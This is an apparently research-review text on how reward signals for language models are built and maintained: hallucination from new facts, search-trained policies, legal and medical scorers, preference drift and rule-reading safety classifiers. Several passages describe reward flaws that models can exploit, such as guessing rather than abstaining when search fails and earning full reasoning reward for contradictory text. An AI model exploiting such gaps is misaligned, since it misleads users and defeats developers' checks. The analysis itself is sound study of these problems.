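Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, 2024) studied the effect of unfamiliar facts more directly, though with supervised fine-tuning rather than DPO. They used a version of Google's PaLM 2 and short questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. For each question they tried ten prompts, taking the model's most likely answer and 16 sampled answers from each. If none of these answers was correct, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of the same size with different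 shares of unknown facts.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on test questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Up to that point, the unknown examples did almost no harm. After 50 passes, the model had learned all the training facts, which shows that fine-tuning can put new facts into the weights. But the model had also become worse at questions it could previously answer.

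The results fit a simple formula closely:

test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of the data that is known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and learned)

When the model didn't know half the facts in the dataset, its accuracy was about 40.6% if it learned only the known half and 36.4% if it learned the unknown half as well. When the dataset contained only unknown facts, 50 passes of training left the model able to answer only 56% of the test questions whose answers it had reliably known before fine-tuning. It answered 96% of them correctly when training stopped early.

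One possible mechanism is that learning a new fact makes the words of its answer more likely even in unrelated contexts. The 2025 paper *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* describes earlier evidence of this effect. In the tax example, a policy that has learned "13,000" for one country might start giving the same figure for others.

Gekhman and colleagues left DPO to future work, and the *FLAME* biography experiment partly addresses it by showing the same kind of harm from preference pairs. But that experiment didn't measure which facts in the chosen answers were unknown to the model, so the harm could have come from the unfamiliar facts, the preference for detail, or both.

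The recall experiments of Yang and colleagues can be reconciled with this because reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning treat unknown facts differently. Their most useful training questions were those whose correct answer never appeared in 128 samples. Training on those questions alone gave about 83% of the full improvement, although many of them would count as unknown by a test like Gekhman's. Supervised fine-tuning makes the model copy the reference answer even if it has no trace of the fact. In GRPO, the correct answer gains probability only after the policy has produced it. If it never does, every answer earns 0 and the question has no effect. Reinforcement learning therefore filters out facts that the model really lacks, which protects the model from some of this harm but also prevents it from learning those facts.

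### Searching when the user asks

A policy that searches before it answers can read a new tax threshold on a current page and repeat it, so it doesn't need the figure in its weights. When the page changes, the next answer can change too, without new labels or training.

Giving a model documents when it answers improves accuracy much more than training does. In the *FLAME* experiment, documents raised the share of correct claims from 39.1% to 55.4%, while the best training method raised it to 41.6%. In tests by Luo and colleagues, documents raised Qwen3-8B's score on biographies from 39.9 to 84.4. Their training method teaches a model to mark doubtful steps in its reasoning and leave them out of the answer. It raised the score to about 50 without documents and up to 88 with them.

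Training can still teach the policy how to search. In *R1-Searcher++*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 8,000 questions that each require several facts. At each step, the policy either recalls something from memory or sends a query to a search tool and reads the results. During training, the tool searched a 2019 copy of Wikipedia.

The reward has three parts. A correct final answer earns 1, and a badly formatted answer loses 2. The third part is a bonus for the correct answer that used the fewest searches. The bonus is twice the variance in the number of searches, up to a limit. If three answers are all correct and used one, two and three searches, the variance is 0.67, and the one-search answer earns a bonus of up to 1.33. If they all used two searches, the bonus is zero. Across four tests, the policy averaged 1.61 searches per question,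 against 2.30 for an earlier version without the bonus, and it answered slightly more questions correctly.

The team then replaced the saved Wikipedia with live Google search without retraining the policy. On Bamboogle, a set of two-step questions, the share of answers that a language-model judge marked as correct rose from 59.2% to 76.0%. Two other policies trained with saved documents also improved when given Google. The policies had learned a procedure for finding and combining information, which still worked after the source changed.

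Bamboogle doesn't directly test recent facts. One of its questions asks who was president of the United States when Citibank was founded, and the answer hasn't changed since 1812. The live web probably helped by covering more topics. GPT-4o mini also summarised the pages before the policy read them, which may account for part of the gain.

*R1-Searcher++* is also designed to store what the policy finds in its weights. When the policy answers correctly by searching, a second model rewrites the solution to reach the answer without a search, and the policy trains on the rewritten text by next-token prediction. This training is separate from the reward. The reinforcement-learning loss leaves out the retrieved passages because the policy didn't write them.

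Removing this step lowered the score for word overlap with the reference answer from 60.8 to 58.1 on Bamboogle and from 33.8 to 31.0 on a second test. Song and colleagues take this as evidence that the policy stores the retrieved information. But the number of searches rose only slightly, from 1.74 to 1.84 on Bamboogle and from 2.06 to 2.09 on the other test. A policy that had memorised many useful facts should need noticeably fewer searches. The rewritten solutions may instead have taught the policy to reason better with information it already had.

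The bonus for fewer searches could lead to wrong answers about facts that change. When the policy is trained with a 2019 copy of Wikipedia and questions based on it, it gets more reward for answering from memory whenever its memory agrees with that period. It could then give an outdated tax threshold without searching, even when a live search engine is available. Including some questions whose answers have changed since pretraining would teach the policy when its memory is unreliable, but *R1-Searcher++* doesn't do this.

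The reward in *R1-Searcher++* treats a refusal and a wrong answer alike, so when a search fails to find an answer, the policy scores no worse by guessing than by refusing. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, argue that rewards of this kind make search agents more likely to invent answers when retrieval fails. They add a reward for declining to answer that depends on how well the model could answer each question before training and how well it is doing during training. This raised precision by up to 10.3% but slightly reduced the number of questions answered correctly.

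## Rewards for specialist knowledge in law and medicine

A program can check a short factual answer against a reference. But legal and medical questions often need longer answers, which can be fluent and well organised while citing the wrong statute or skipping a safety check. A scorer trained on general chat may not detect these errors, because the people who labelled its data probably wouldn't have noticed them. *MedPRMBench* (2026) lists 14 types of clinical error, such as considering too few alternative diagnoses, and notes that tests of step-by-step scorers mostly come from mathematics and don't cover such errors.

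General scorers can consistently favour the answers that clinicians reject. In *CLR-voyance* (2026), clinicians compared models' answers to medical cases. On spine cases where they had a clear favourite, they chose the study's own 8-billion-parameter model over a rival 85.6% of the time. All but one of the ready-made preference models agreed with the clinicians on less than 15% of these pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing. On obesity cases, the same scorers agreed with the clinicians 72% to 80% of the time.

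Developers can bring expert knowledge into the score by collecting preference pairs from experts, writing criteria for a good answer (a *rubric*), or letting the scorer consult a source such as a clinical guideline. Many systems combine these methods.

### What an expert's choice records

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 choices that more than 736 clinicians made between model answers. The clinicians also rated the answers on separate criteria, so the team could compare each choice with that clinician's ratings. In 5,168 comparisons with the necessary ratings, clinicians rarely chose the answer they had rated as less accurate (2.1%) or more harmful (4.0%). But in 39% of cases the chosen answer was no more accurate than the other, and in 46% it was no safer.

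The team concludes that preference is a poor proxy for safety. The percentages alone support a milder conclusion, because they include ties, and a clinician who sees two safe answers has to choose on other grounds. The more serious problem is that a preference label doesn't show whether both answers are safe or both are dangerous.

Accuracy and harmlessness together explained the clinicians' choices about as well as length, clarity and completeness did, with scores of 0.55 and 0.59 on a measure of fit where 1 is perfect. Elhassan and colleagues call length, clarity and completeness surface features, but completeness doesn't seem to belong in that group, since an incomplete answer may leave out a warning that matters to the patient.

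Preference pairs from experts are also expensive. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes collecting them from clinicians' daily work with an AI system. When a clinician overrides a recommendation, the clinician's action becomes the chosen answer and the recommendation becomes the rejected one. The method gives more weight to more capable clinicians and adds patients' outcomes as they become known. Outcomes would supply information that a preference label lacks, although nobody observes what would have happened under the rejected treatment.

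### Judging answers about Chinese law

Two unrelated benchmarks from autumn 2026 are named LegalRewardBench. One covers Chinese law and the other covers criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria.

*LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a Chinese benchmark of 1,331 pairs of answers to legal tasks that range from reciting statutes to drafting indictments. Annotators with legal training used a reference answer to write a rubric for each question. The team then scored candidate answers with rules or a language model, and kept a pair only if a human annotator agreed about which answer was better.

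Claude Opus 4.7, a general model used as a judge, picked the better answer 86.9% of the time, compared with 78.3% for the best fine-tuned reward model. In a repeat check of 5% of the pairs, human annotators agreed only around 80% of the time, so the top score may be close to the limit of what the labels can measure.

Huang and colleagues conclude that strong general models are currently the most robust judges and that fine-tuned reward models transfer poorly to law. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second is less clear because the fine-tuned models tested were much smaller than the leading general models. A Skywork reward model based on Qwen3-8B scored 78.1%, while Qwen3-8B itself scored 75.7%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the newer Skywork model scored 70.9% and the plain model 67.4%, although an older Skywork model did no better than the plain one. General preference training therefore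 seems to have helped slightly among models of the same size.

The team also tried several ways to improve the judges:

| Judge | No help | Writes its own rubric first | Sees the reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.9% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.5% | 80.7% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80.7% | 71.8% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.8% | 78.2% | 86.1% |

Rubrics that the judges wrote themselves didn't reliably help. Huang and colleagues suggest that these rubrics were too generic, with criteria of clarity and completeness rather than the specific legal issue. Reference answers helped every judge, but partly because the annotators had used the same answers to write the rubrics behind the labels. A user's new legal question also doesn't come with a reference answer.

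Training on about 39,000 legal pairs labelled by GPT-5.2 gave mixed results. Qwen3-8B fell from 75.7% to 73.0% when trained as an ordinary reward model but rose to 79.0% when trained as a judge that writes out its verdict. The older Qwen2.5-7B gained 5 to 7 points from either kind of training.

Better judging led to somewhat better answers. When Claude Opus 4.5 picked the best of four answers by a small model, the average score on two other legal tests rose from 51.0 to 54.3. Each test had only 50 questions, so this difference is uncertain.

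### Criteria that feed both DPO and a reward model

Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *LexReward*, worked with legal experts to divide the quality of a Chinese legal answer into three parts:

- *Style* compares features such as legal vocabulary and sentence length with those of real court judgments.
- *Element* covers the parties, facts, statutes and decision.
- *Chain* covers the order, completeness and correctness of the reasoning, and whether it repeats itself.

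Simple rules score Style, a language model scores Element, and either rules or a language model scores Chain, depending on the task. If an answer gets 1 for the parties, 0.8 for the facts, 0 for the statutes and 1 for the decision, its Element score is the average, 0.7. A developer can see from the separate scores that the statutes are the problem.

Cai and colleagues used these scores to rank answers from five models and turned the rankings into preference pairs. They ran DPO on the pairs and also used them to train explicit reward models called LexRM, one for each part of the rubric. A trained reward model can separate answers that tie under a rubric, which happens often. When used to choose among candidate answers, the Element rubric averaged 60.3 on the legal tasks, the corresponding LexRM 66.3, and a general Skywork reward model 68.0.

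The table shows the results of training Qwen3-8B with each signal. The "outcome reward" checks the final answer or, for Style, word overlap with a reference text.

| Training | Style (out of 10) | Element | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.08 | 57.8 | 53.6 |
| DPO on the rubric's pairs | 5.21 | 58.1 | 54.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.32 | 60.6 | 56.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO with an outcome reward | 8.43 | 60.9 | 55.3 |
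| Fine-tuning, then GRPO with LexRM | 8.54 | 66.7 | 56.4 |

DPO barely changed the Element score, while GRPO with LexRM raised the fine-tuned model's score by six points. GRPO started from a model that already scored higher than the DPO policy, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two methods. The last two rows are better matched, and comparing them suggests that scoring the content of the whole answer can improve the model more than checking the conclusion, at least for Element. Chain improved only slightly with any method.

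The Style figures need care too. An answer can sound exactly like a judge and still apply the wrong law.

### Rewarding an answer for admitting that the source is missing

The Victorian benchmark tests whether a scorer can tell a supported legal answer from an unsupported one. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) gave four language models 100 expert-written questions about a handbook of Victorian criminal law, with ten passages for each question. One passage contained the answer in half the conditions, and in the rest the team removed that passage and everything else from the same part of the handbook.

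Another language model labelled the answers. When the evidence was missing, an answer saying so ranked above any attempt to answer. For example, if the passages didn't give a defendant's sentence, "The provided context is insufficient" would rank above "five years imprisonment". When the evidence was present, two answers were compared on whether they attempted an answer, then on faithfulness to the passages, legal correctness and completeness, in that order, until they differed. The procedure produced 1,220 pairs.

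Franzone and colleagues then trained models with DPO and used them as scorers. Each answer's score was the average log-probability of its tokens, computed without a reference model. The table gives Ministral-8B's accuracy on the Victorian test pairs.

| Training pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.3% |
| General pairs about using retrieved text | 67.6% |
| Victorian legal pairs | 61.9% |
| Victorian pairs with balanced lengths | 81.8% |
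| General pairs and balanced Victorian pairs | 84.9% |

The original legal pairs helped less than general ones. Admissions that evidence is missing tend to be shorter than complete legal answers, and this difference can make it harder for the scorer to learn to judge evidence. The team rewrote refusals and bad answers to make them closer in length to good answers, and accuracy rose by about 20 points. The rewritten refusals used templates, so the scorer may also have learned to recognise their wording.

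The benefits of training partly transferred to US law. Before DPO, Ministral-8B almost always answered "yes" to yes-or-no questions about housing statutes. After DPO, its accuracy on these questions rose from 54.2% to 70.4%. It gained only 4 points on bar-exam questions, which is within the margin of error, and two Qwen models gained less than 3 points on either test.

No lawyer checked the labels. When three other language models relabelled the answers, the same answer stayed preferred in about 92% of the pairs, but different models can make the same mistake. The team also didn't test whether the trained models write better legal answers.

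### Turning paths between medical facts into a reward

A knowledge graph stores facts as links, such as "levothyroxine treats hypothyroidism". Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, used a medical graph to generate multiple-choice questions, each with a path of links that leads to the answer. The reward has two parts. A correct answer earns 0.1 and a wrong one loses 1. The model's written reasoning then earns

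path reward = min( 1.2 × coverage + 0.3 × [at least two matches], 1.5 )

where coverage is the share of the path's terms that appear in the reasoning. Repetitive text reduces the path reward.

Suppose a tired patient who always feels cold has a raised level of TSH, a hormone that stimulates the thyroid. The path runs from raised TSH to hypothyroidism, an underactive thyroid, and from there to levothyroxine, the drug that treats it. Counting each name as one term, four possible responses would earn the following:

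| Response | Coverage | Path reward | Answer reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names all three, chooses levothyroxine | 3/3 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Names the disease and the drug, chooses levothyroxine | 2/3 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Names only the drug and chooses it | 1/3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Names all three, chooses another drug | 3/3 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 |

A response that names the wrong drug with thorough reasoning gets the same reward as one that names the right drug with hardly any reasoning. The formula also doesn't check how the reasoning connects the terms, so a response that said "raised TSH rules out hypothyroidism, so levothyroxine would be dangerous" would still get the full path reward.

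The method nonetheless did well in tests. Kansal and Jha fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 19,660 questions and ran GRPO on 5,000 more, all with paths of one to three links. On 3,675 new questions with paths of two to five links, the model answered 83.6% correctly, compared with 76.0% for a model fine-tuned on all the training questions without reinforcement learning. On five-link questions, whose paths were longer than any in training, it scored 89.3% and beat both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

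Much less of this gain comes from the graph path than the paper's title suggests. The team tested the rewards separately on an 8-billion-parameter model:

| Reward in GRPO | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No GRPO, fine-tuning only | 70.9% |
| Answer only, with a heavy penalty for errors | 79.5% |
| Path only | 79.3% |
| Path and answer, with the heavy penalty | 82.2% |
| Path and answer, without the heavy penalty | 68.0% |

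The answer reward alone gained 8.7 points, and adding the path to it gained 2.7. Without a heavy penalty for wrong answers, the combination did worse than no reinforcement learning.

The test questions also came from the same graph, so the results can't show how the method handles facts that are missing from the graph or wrong in it. Even a correct path can include steps that seem unrelated to the question. One question, for example, describes a teenager with the bone cancer Ewing's sarcoma and concerns steroids and pregnancy. Its printed path passes through brain tumours and the drug hydroxycarbamide, but the model answered correctly without mentioning either.

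### Checking each step against guidelines

In *Med-PRM* (2025), Yun, Sohn and colleagues trained a reward model to score each step of a written diagnosis using retrieved guidelines and other medical literature. A language model labelled the training steps by comparing them with the documents and the known correct answer. Once trained, the reward model receives the documents but not the answer. A solution's score is its lowest step score, so a solution with steps scored 0.9, 0.95 and 0.2 scores 0.2.

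Earlier methods labeled a reasoning step by having a model continue from it several times and counting how often it reached the right answer. On hard questions, a sound first step could get a bad label because every continuation later went wrong. Medical experts labeled 180 steps from six questions. On the hard questions, their labels had a correlation of 0.71 with Med-PRM's and at most 0.34 with those of the older methods.

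In one case, a reasoning step gave a blockage in a fetus's urethra as the cause of excess amniotic fluid. According to a retrieved document, this blockage causes too little fluid. The reward fell sharply at that step, while a conventional step scorer without the document gave the step a high score.

On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 68.8% accuracy with single answers. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 74.9%, and weighting the votes by Med-PRM's scores raised it to 78.2%. Yun and colleagues also fine-tuned the policy on solutions the reward model scored highly, but its single-answer accuracy fell slightly, to 67.2%. The experiment therefore shows that guideline checks help to choose among answers, but it doesn't show that they improve the policy.

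Bhatt and Zitnik (2026) trained a policy with guidelines in *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* and encountered a conflict. The table shows results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on questions from cancer guidelines. Adherence measures how well the model's reasoning follows the guideline.

| Training | Accuracy | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 47.2 |
| Fine-tuning on answers, then GRPO on answers | 80.1 | 54.5 |
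| Fine-tuning on answers and one guideline path, then GRPO on both | 68.2 | 71.6 |
| GUIDER | 82.5 | 73.5 |

Training on a single path taught the model to follow guidelines but made its answers much less accurate. A guideline path may end by recommending a test when the question asks for a treatment. Several paths may also be valid. For instance, British and Brazilian heart guidelines reach the same advice about a blood test by different routes.

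GUIDER, the team's method, has the model propose four guideline paths and rewards the policy for resembling them. The reward is larger for resembling proposals that cover more of a reference path. A wrong final answer gets no reward, however good its path, which avoids the problem with the levothyroxine example. However, a valid path that shares no steps with the reference adds no reward. Matching also relies on shared words, so it can miss the same clinical decision when it is worded differently.

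### What each remedy can hold, and what happens when something is missing

| Remedy | Can represent | Main cost | Effect of a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert pairs | Judgements that are hard to put into rules | Expert time for every pair | The scorer guesses from the cases it has seen |
| Rubric | Separate faults with separate scores | Expert time to write and test the criteria | Faults outside the criteria cost nothing |
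| Knowledge graph | Links between named facts | Building the graph | Sound reasoning through a missing link loses reward |
| Guidelines or statutes | Conditions and exceptions in full | Finding and reading the right passages | Depends on how the scorer treats missing evidence |

Suppose charities are exempt from the tax threshold. A tax lawyer comparing two answers might prefer the one that mentions the exemption, even if nobody had asked for it. A rubric that covers only the threshold and the statute would give both answers full marks. A scorer with access to the statute could catch the omission, but only if its search retrieved the section on charities and it checked for omissions as well as errors.

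Med-PRM's training data cost less than $20, whereas Yun and colleagues estimate that the data for UltraMedical, another medical model, cost about $20,000. Med-PRM's data could cost so little because other people had already written the guidelines and exam questions. In a field without such material, experts would have to write it first.

Missing evidence is hardest to handle because the right response depends on why it is missing. Franzone and colleagues reward the scorer for preferring an abstention, which is sensible if a lawyer can then look further. But their rule is based only on the ten passages provided, so it would also reward the scorer for preferring a refusal to a correct answer from the model's own knowledge. A similar doubt applies to OpenReward's medical pairs, in which the preferred answers were written from one document.

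A reward can also err by skipping checks. *FaithMed* (2026) combines a rubric with search and scores each step of medical reasoning on the criteria that apply to it, such as whether the model asks a good question, finds evidence, appraises it and applies it. It uses the last two criteria only after a search has returned something, so it doesn't test the use of evidence in an answer that follows an empty search.

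## What happens when facts, rules or preferences change

A reward that was right when developers built it can become wrong later, for example when authorities revise medical guidelines or statutes. Changes in facts, rules and people's preferences can all cause this, and each kind of change needs a different remedy.

When a fact changes, or researchers learn that an accepted one was wrong, developers can check an outside source for what is true now. When a developer or an authority changes a rule, developers can read it in the new text. For example, a developer that decides its model should stop giving drug doses to anonymous users doesn't need a survey or search to learn the new rule. But when people come to like different kinds of answers, developers have to collect new judgements, because no document can establish what people now prefer.

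The same change can be more than one of these kinds, a change of fact, rule or preference. When a government changes a tax threshold, for example, it changes a rule and also a fact that models report.

### A reversed guideline

Suppose a medical guideline recommends drug A as the first treatment for an illness. Developers collect 2,000 preference pairs about treating it, and clinicians almost always choose the answer that recommends A over the one that recommends drug B. A year later, a large trial finds that A does most patients more harm than good. The revised guideline recommends B first, and A only for patients who can't take B. The trial result is a new fact, the revised guideline is a new rule, and clinicians who have read it will prefer different answers.

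| Signal | Favours after the reversal | To correct the signal | To correct the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | A | Replace the outdated pairs | Run DPO again |
| Frozen reward model | A | Replace the pairs and retrain the reward model | Run reinforcement learning again |
| Renewed labels | A, until new labels arrive | Inform the labellers and collect pairs that contrast A with B | Train on the new labels |
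| Scorer that reads written rules | A, until someone edits the text | Edit the text and test the result | Train against the scorer again |
| Scorer with live search | B, if it finds and trusts the new guideline | Nothing, unless it searches a saved copy | Train against the scorer again |

The last column has an entry in every row because correcting a reward doesn't change a policy that has already finished training. The policy will keep recommending A until the developers train it again.

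With offline DPO, swapping the labels on the old pairs may be the easiest fix, but it works only if the two answers differ only in the drug they recommend. If the answer that recommends A is also clearer and warns patients not to drive, swapping the labels would train the policy to write less clearly and drop the warning. Adding new pairs without removing the old ones is slow, because it might take more than 2,000 new comparisons to outweigh them. Deleting the outdated pairs and writing new ones is better, provided the developers can find the outdated pairs.

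With a frozen reward model, the policy may recommend A more consistently the longer it trains, even on prompts that no clinician has judged.

Renewed labels help only if clinicians can compare answers that recommend A with answers that recommend B. If 1% of the policy's answers recommend B, only about 2% of random pairs contain one of each, and in almost all the others clinicians would be choosing between two outdated answers. Someone therefore has to write answers that recommend B, or give the policy the new guideline and ask for them. Labellers also have to know about the reversal, because those who don't will still choose A.

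When a scorer uses written rules, the rules should state the new recommendation and the exception for patients who can't take B. The instruction "Follow the current guideline" may have no effect, because the scorer might apply the guideline it learned in its own training.

Only the scorer with live search can detect the reversal without human help. But its searches will also return years of pages that recommend A, and it has to determine that the latest guideline overrides them. The policy also has to generate an answer that recommends B before the scorer can reward that answer.

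In the meantime, developers can protect users without changing the policy's weights by adding the new guideline to the policy's prompt or using a corrected scorer to check answers before users see them.

### Giving older preferences less weight

Developers who know what has changed can look for the affected pairs, but they often don't know, especially when tastes shift gradually. NS-DPO is designed for this situation. It is Son and colleagues' version of DPO, which multiplies each pair's loss by γ raised to the power of the pair's age.

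The method replaces the fixed reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with one that depends on time:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ at time t) = σ( r(x, y₁, t) − r(x, y₂, t) )

The aim is to learn the reward at the present time, T. Older labels are still useful if the reward hasn't changed too much since then, and the theory turns this condition into an assumption. Preferences may change suddenly or slowly, but the total change over the whole period must stay below a known limit, B. If d numbers define the reward, Son and colleagues recommend

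γ = 1 − √( B / (dT) )

so more drift calls for a lower γ, which discounts old labels faster. Their proof also requires some labels from every time step and applies to a simplified policy rather than a full language model. The guaranteed limit on the policy's loss of reward shrinks slowly as data accumulate. Halving it takes about 16 times as many pairs, compared with 4 times for standard offline methods that assume a fixed reward.

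Son and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data in which the reward, defined by eight numbers, changed partway through. The numbers stayed the same for 33 time steps, moved gradually to new values over the next 33, and stayed there for the last 34. Each step supplied 20 pairs, and the test used 100 new pairs from step 101. The total drift is about 3.1, for which the formula gives a γ of about 0.94.

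Ordinary DPO failed to adapt to the change. NS-DPO ranked more than 80% of the test pairs correctly for any γ between 0.5 and 0.97, so developers may not need to know exactly how much drift there is. A method that used only the most recent pairs eventually did about as well, but it was more sensitive to its settings. It worked best when it used pairs from the last 33 steps, which all came after the change. Using more steps added conflicting labels, and using only ten slowed training.

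The team then trained Llama 2 7B on data with simulated changes. In one test, the preferred answers to survey questions about global issues shifted gradually from those of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO ranked more than 60% of the test pairs correctly, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the time step to each prompt could in principle let ordinary DPO learn the change, but it made little difference.

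In other tests, the labels switched from one automatic scorer to another, such as from a helpfulness score to a safety score. When the switch came late and changed most of the labels, NS-DPO was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than the methods that ignore time. When the scorer stayed the same, it matched ordinary DPO. The discount helps after a late switch because it gives recent pairs more weight. If the labels change with 20 of 100 steps left, only 20% of the pairs have new labels, but with γ at 0.95 those pairs get about 65% of the total weight.

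These results are encouraging, but all the drift was simulated, and some tests gave NS-DPO information that developers may not have. For the switch from helpfulness to safety, the team set γ with a formula that uses the time of the change. If the change came 20 steps before the end, γ would be about 0.77 and the older labels would have only about 0.5% of the weight. A developer who knew the date could get almost the same result by deleting the older labels. The tests also measured how well the implicit reward ranked pairs, which doesn't show that the policy would write the newly preferred answers.

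### Old is not the same as wrong

NS-DPO discounts pairs based only on their age. In the guideline example, it would reduce the influence of the outdated pairs about drug A, but also of old pairs about other drugs or about how to explain a diagnosis kindly. If no one has recently compared answers on those other topics, the policy could lose good behaviour.

A newer judgement isn't always better. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Over three to five sessions, 404 participants saw six of the choices repeatedly. They changed their answers about 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

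Keswani and colleagues fitted simple models to each person's choices and found signs that the choices changed for different reasons. Some participants came to rely on fewer of the patients' characteristics, while the choices of others seemed to vary at random. A later choice deserves more weight if the person has reflected and changed their mind, but the earlier one may be better if they have become tired. The choices alone aren't enough to tell which happened, and NS-DPO gives more weight to the later one either way. The sessions covered at most about two weeks, so the study is better evidence about how steady people's judgements are than about long-term changes in taste.

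Longer-term evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) tracked votes on pairs of models that had not changed. For more than a year, voters increasingly rejected both answers as bad. The trend also appeared among returning voters, so new users don't explain all of it. But when voters in 2024 did choose an answer, they picked the stronger model about as often at the end of the year as at the start.

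This kind of drift may leave most preference labels correct. If people lower their opinion of both answers equally, the old label is still right, and discounting it would waste useful data. However, a scorer that gives a pass or a mark out of ten would become too lenient, because it relies on an absolute standard. The Arena result concerns which model is stronger overall, so it doesn't rule out changes in narrower preferences, such as how long an answer should be.

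A user's preferences can also change, and the conversation history may already contain the new ones. If so, the model shouldn't need retraining, but *HorizonBench* (2026) found that models often answer with the old preference. All 25 models tested did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by 2.7 points on average. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time overall. Accuracy was also low for unchanged preferences, so much of the difficulty seems to be finding the relevant part of a long history.

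### Scorers that read their rules

If a rule is stored as text, developers can replace it instead of outweighing the old version with new examples. Two earlier methods led to current scorers that use written rules. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model uses a list of written principles to judge and revise answers. The original version trained a reward model on those judgements, so changing the principles meant producing new AI labels and training a new reward model. Rule-based rewards, which OpenAI published in 2024, use a language model to check answers against narrower written rules and combine the results into a reward.

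OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two open models that take a set of rules and a piece of content, reason in writing, and decide whether the content breaks the rules. A conventional safety classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples rather than from the rules themselves, so it needs retraining when the rules change. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a developer can edit the written rules instead. OpenAI says it can update the rules for Safety Reasoner, its internal version, faster than it could retrain a classifier.

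These models mainly check content in deployed systems, though developers could also use their verdicts as a training reward. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) and *SingGuard* (2026) present other safety models that accept rules as text, and SingGuard also accepts images.

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained RewardAnything, an 8-billion-parameter reward model based on Qwen3, to read a principle, such as a preference for concise language without jargon, and rank several answers by how well they follow it. They trained it on 150 principles and tested it on 50 others. RewardAnything ordered 81.9% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 71.3% for Qwen3-8B without the extra training and 63% to 71% for three conventional reward models.

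The test supports the claim that a scorer can apply principles it wasn't trained on. But four language models produced the rankings used as the correct answers, and even though people checked those rankings, the test may favour scorers that judge as those models do. It also compares different principles and doesn't measure whether a scorer responds to a small edit to a rule, which is what a developer needs when a guideline changes.

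### Testing an edit

An edit to a rule should change the verdicts it is meant to change and no others. *Jev-Guard* (2026) tested this by freezing a model that checks the actions of AI agents and editing rules on subjects such as publication and data retention. The model's safety verdict was right in all 30 cases where the edit should have changed it, but in only 24 of the 30 where it should have stayed the same. In the other six, the model wrongly marked keeping data for 14 days as unsafe.

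The same model also outputs whether an action complies with the rules. When the limit for keeping data fell from 90 days to 30, the model still labeled all six cases that had become violations as "compliant". A developer who tested only the safety verdict would have missed this error.

Other scorers followed rule changes less well. *LPG* (2026) took content that broke a rule and deleted only that rule, so the content became acceptable. Qwen3-4B correctly changed its verdict 64% of the time, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model built to apply custom rules, correctly changed its verdict only 36% of the time. It may have learned what usually counts as unsafe and kept applying that standard after the rule was deleted.

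In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the criteria for medical answers. Their judge, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict for only 16.8% of answers from one model and 32.2% of answers from another. These figures probably make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because reversing a criterion doesn't always reverse the right verdict. For example, an answer that mentions neither drug A nor drug B fails both "recommends A" and "recommends B". The judge was also small, and it had trouble when the answer changed too. When the criterion stayed the same and the answer was reversed, it changed its verdict only 37.7% of the time.

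Guidelines are harder to apply when they have exceptions. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify every rule that a conversation broke. Some sets of rules could be applied one by one. Others had exceptions and extra conditions, and the hardest also used invented concepts that the models couldn't have already learned. The table shows how often a model found exactly the right set of broken rules.

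| Scorer | How it read the rules | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | All at once | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | One at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | All at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | One at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The measure is strict, because the average conversation broke about six rules and missing one made the whole answer wrong. The results date from June 2026, and newer models may do better. Still, gpt-oss-safeguard improved from 2.0% to 42.3% on exceptions and conditions when it received one rule at a time with the relevant context already organised. For the reversed guideline, it would make sense to give the scorer the new recommendation and its exception together, without the rest of a long rulebook.

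In an OpenAI test that required correct verdicts under several sets of rules at once, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b was right on only 46.3% of items and Safety Reasoner on 52.2% (*Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, 2025). OpenAI also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than a model that reasons from the written rules. A conventional classifier may therefore be the better choice for a stable rule with plenty of examples.

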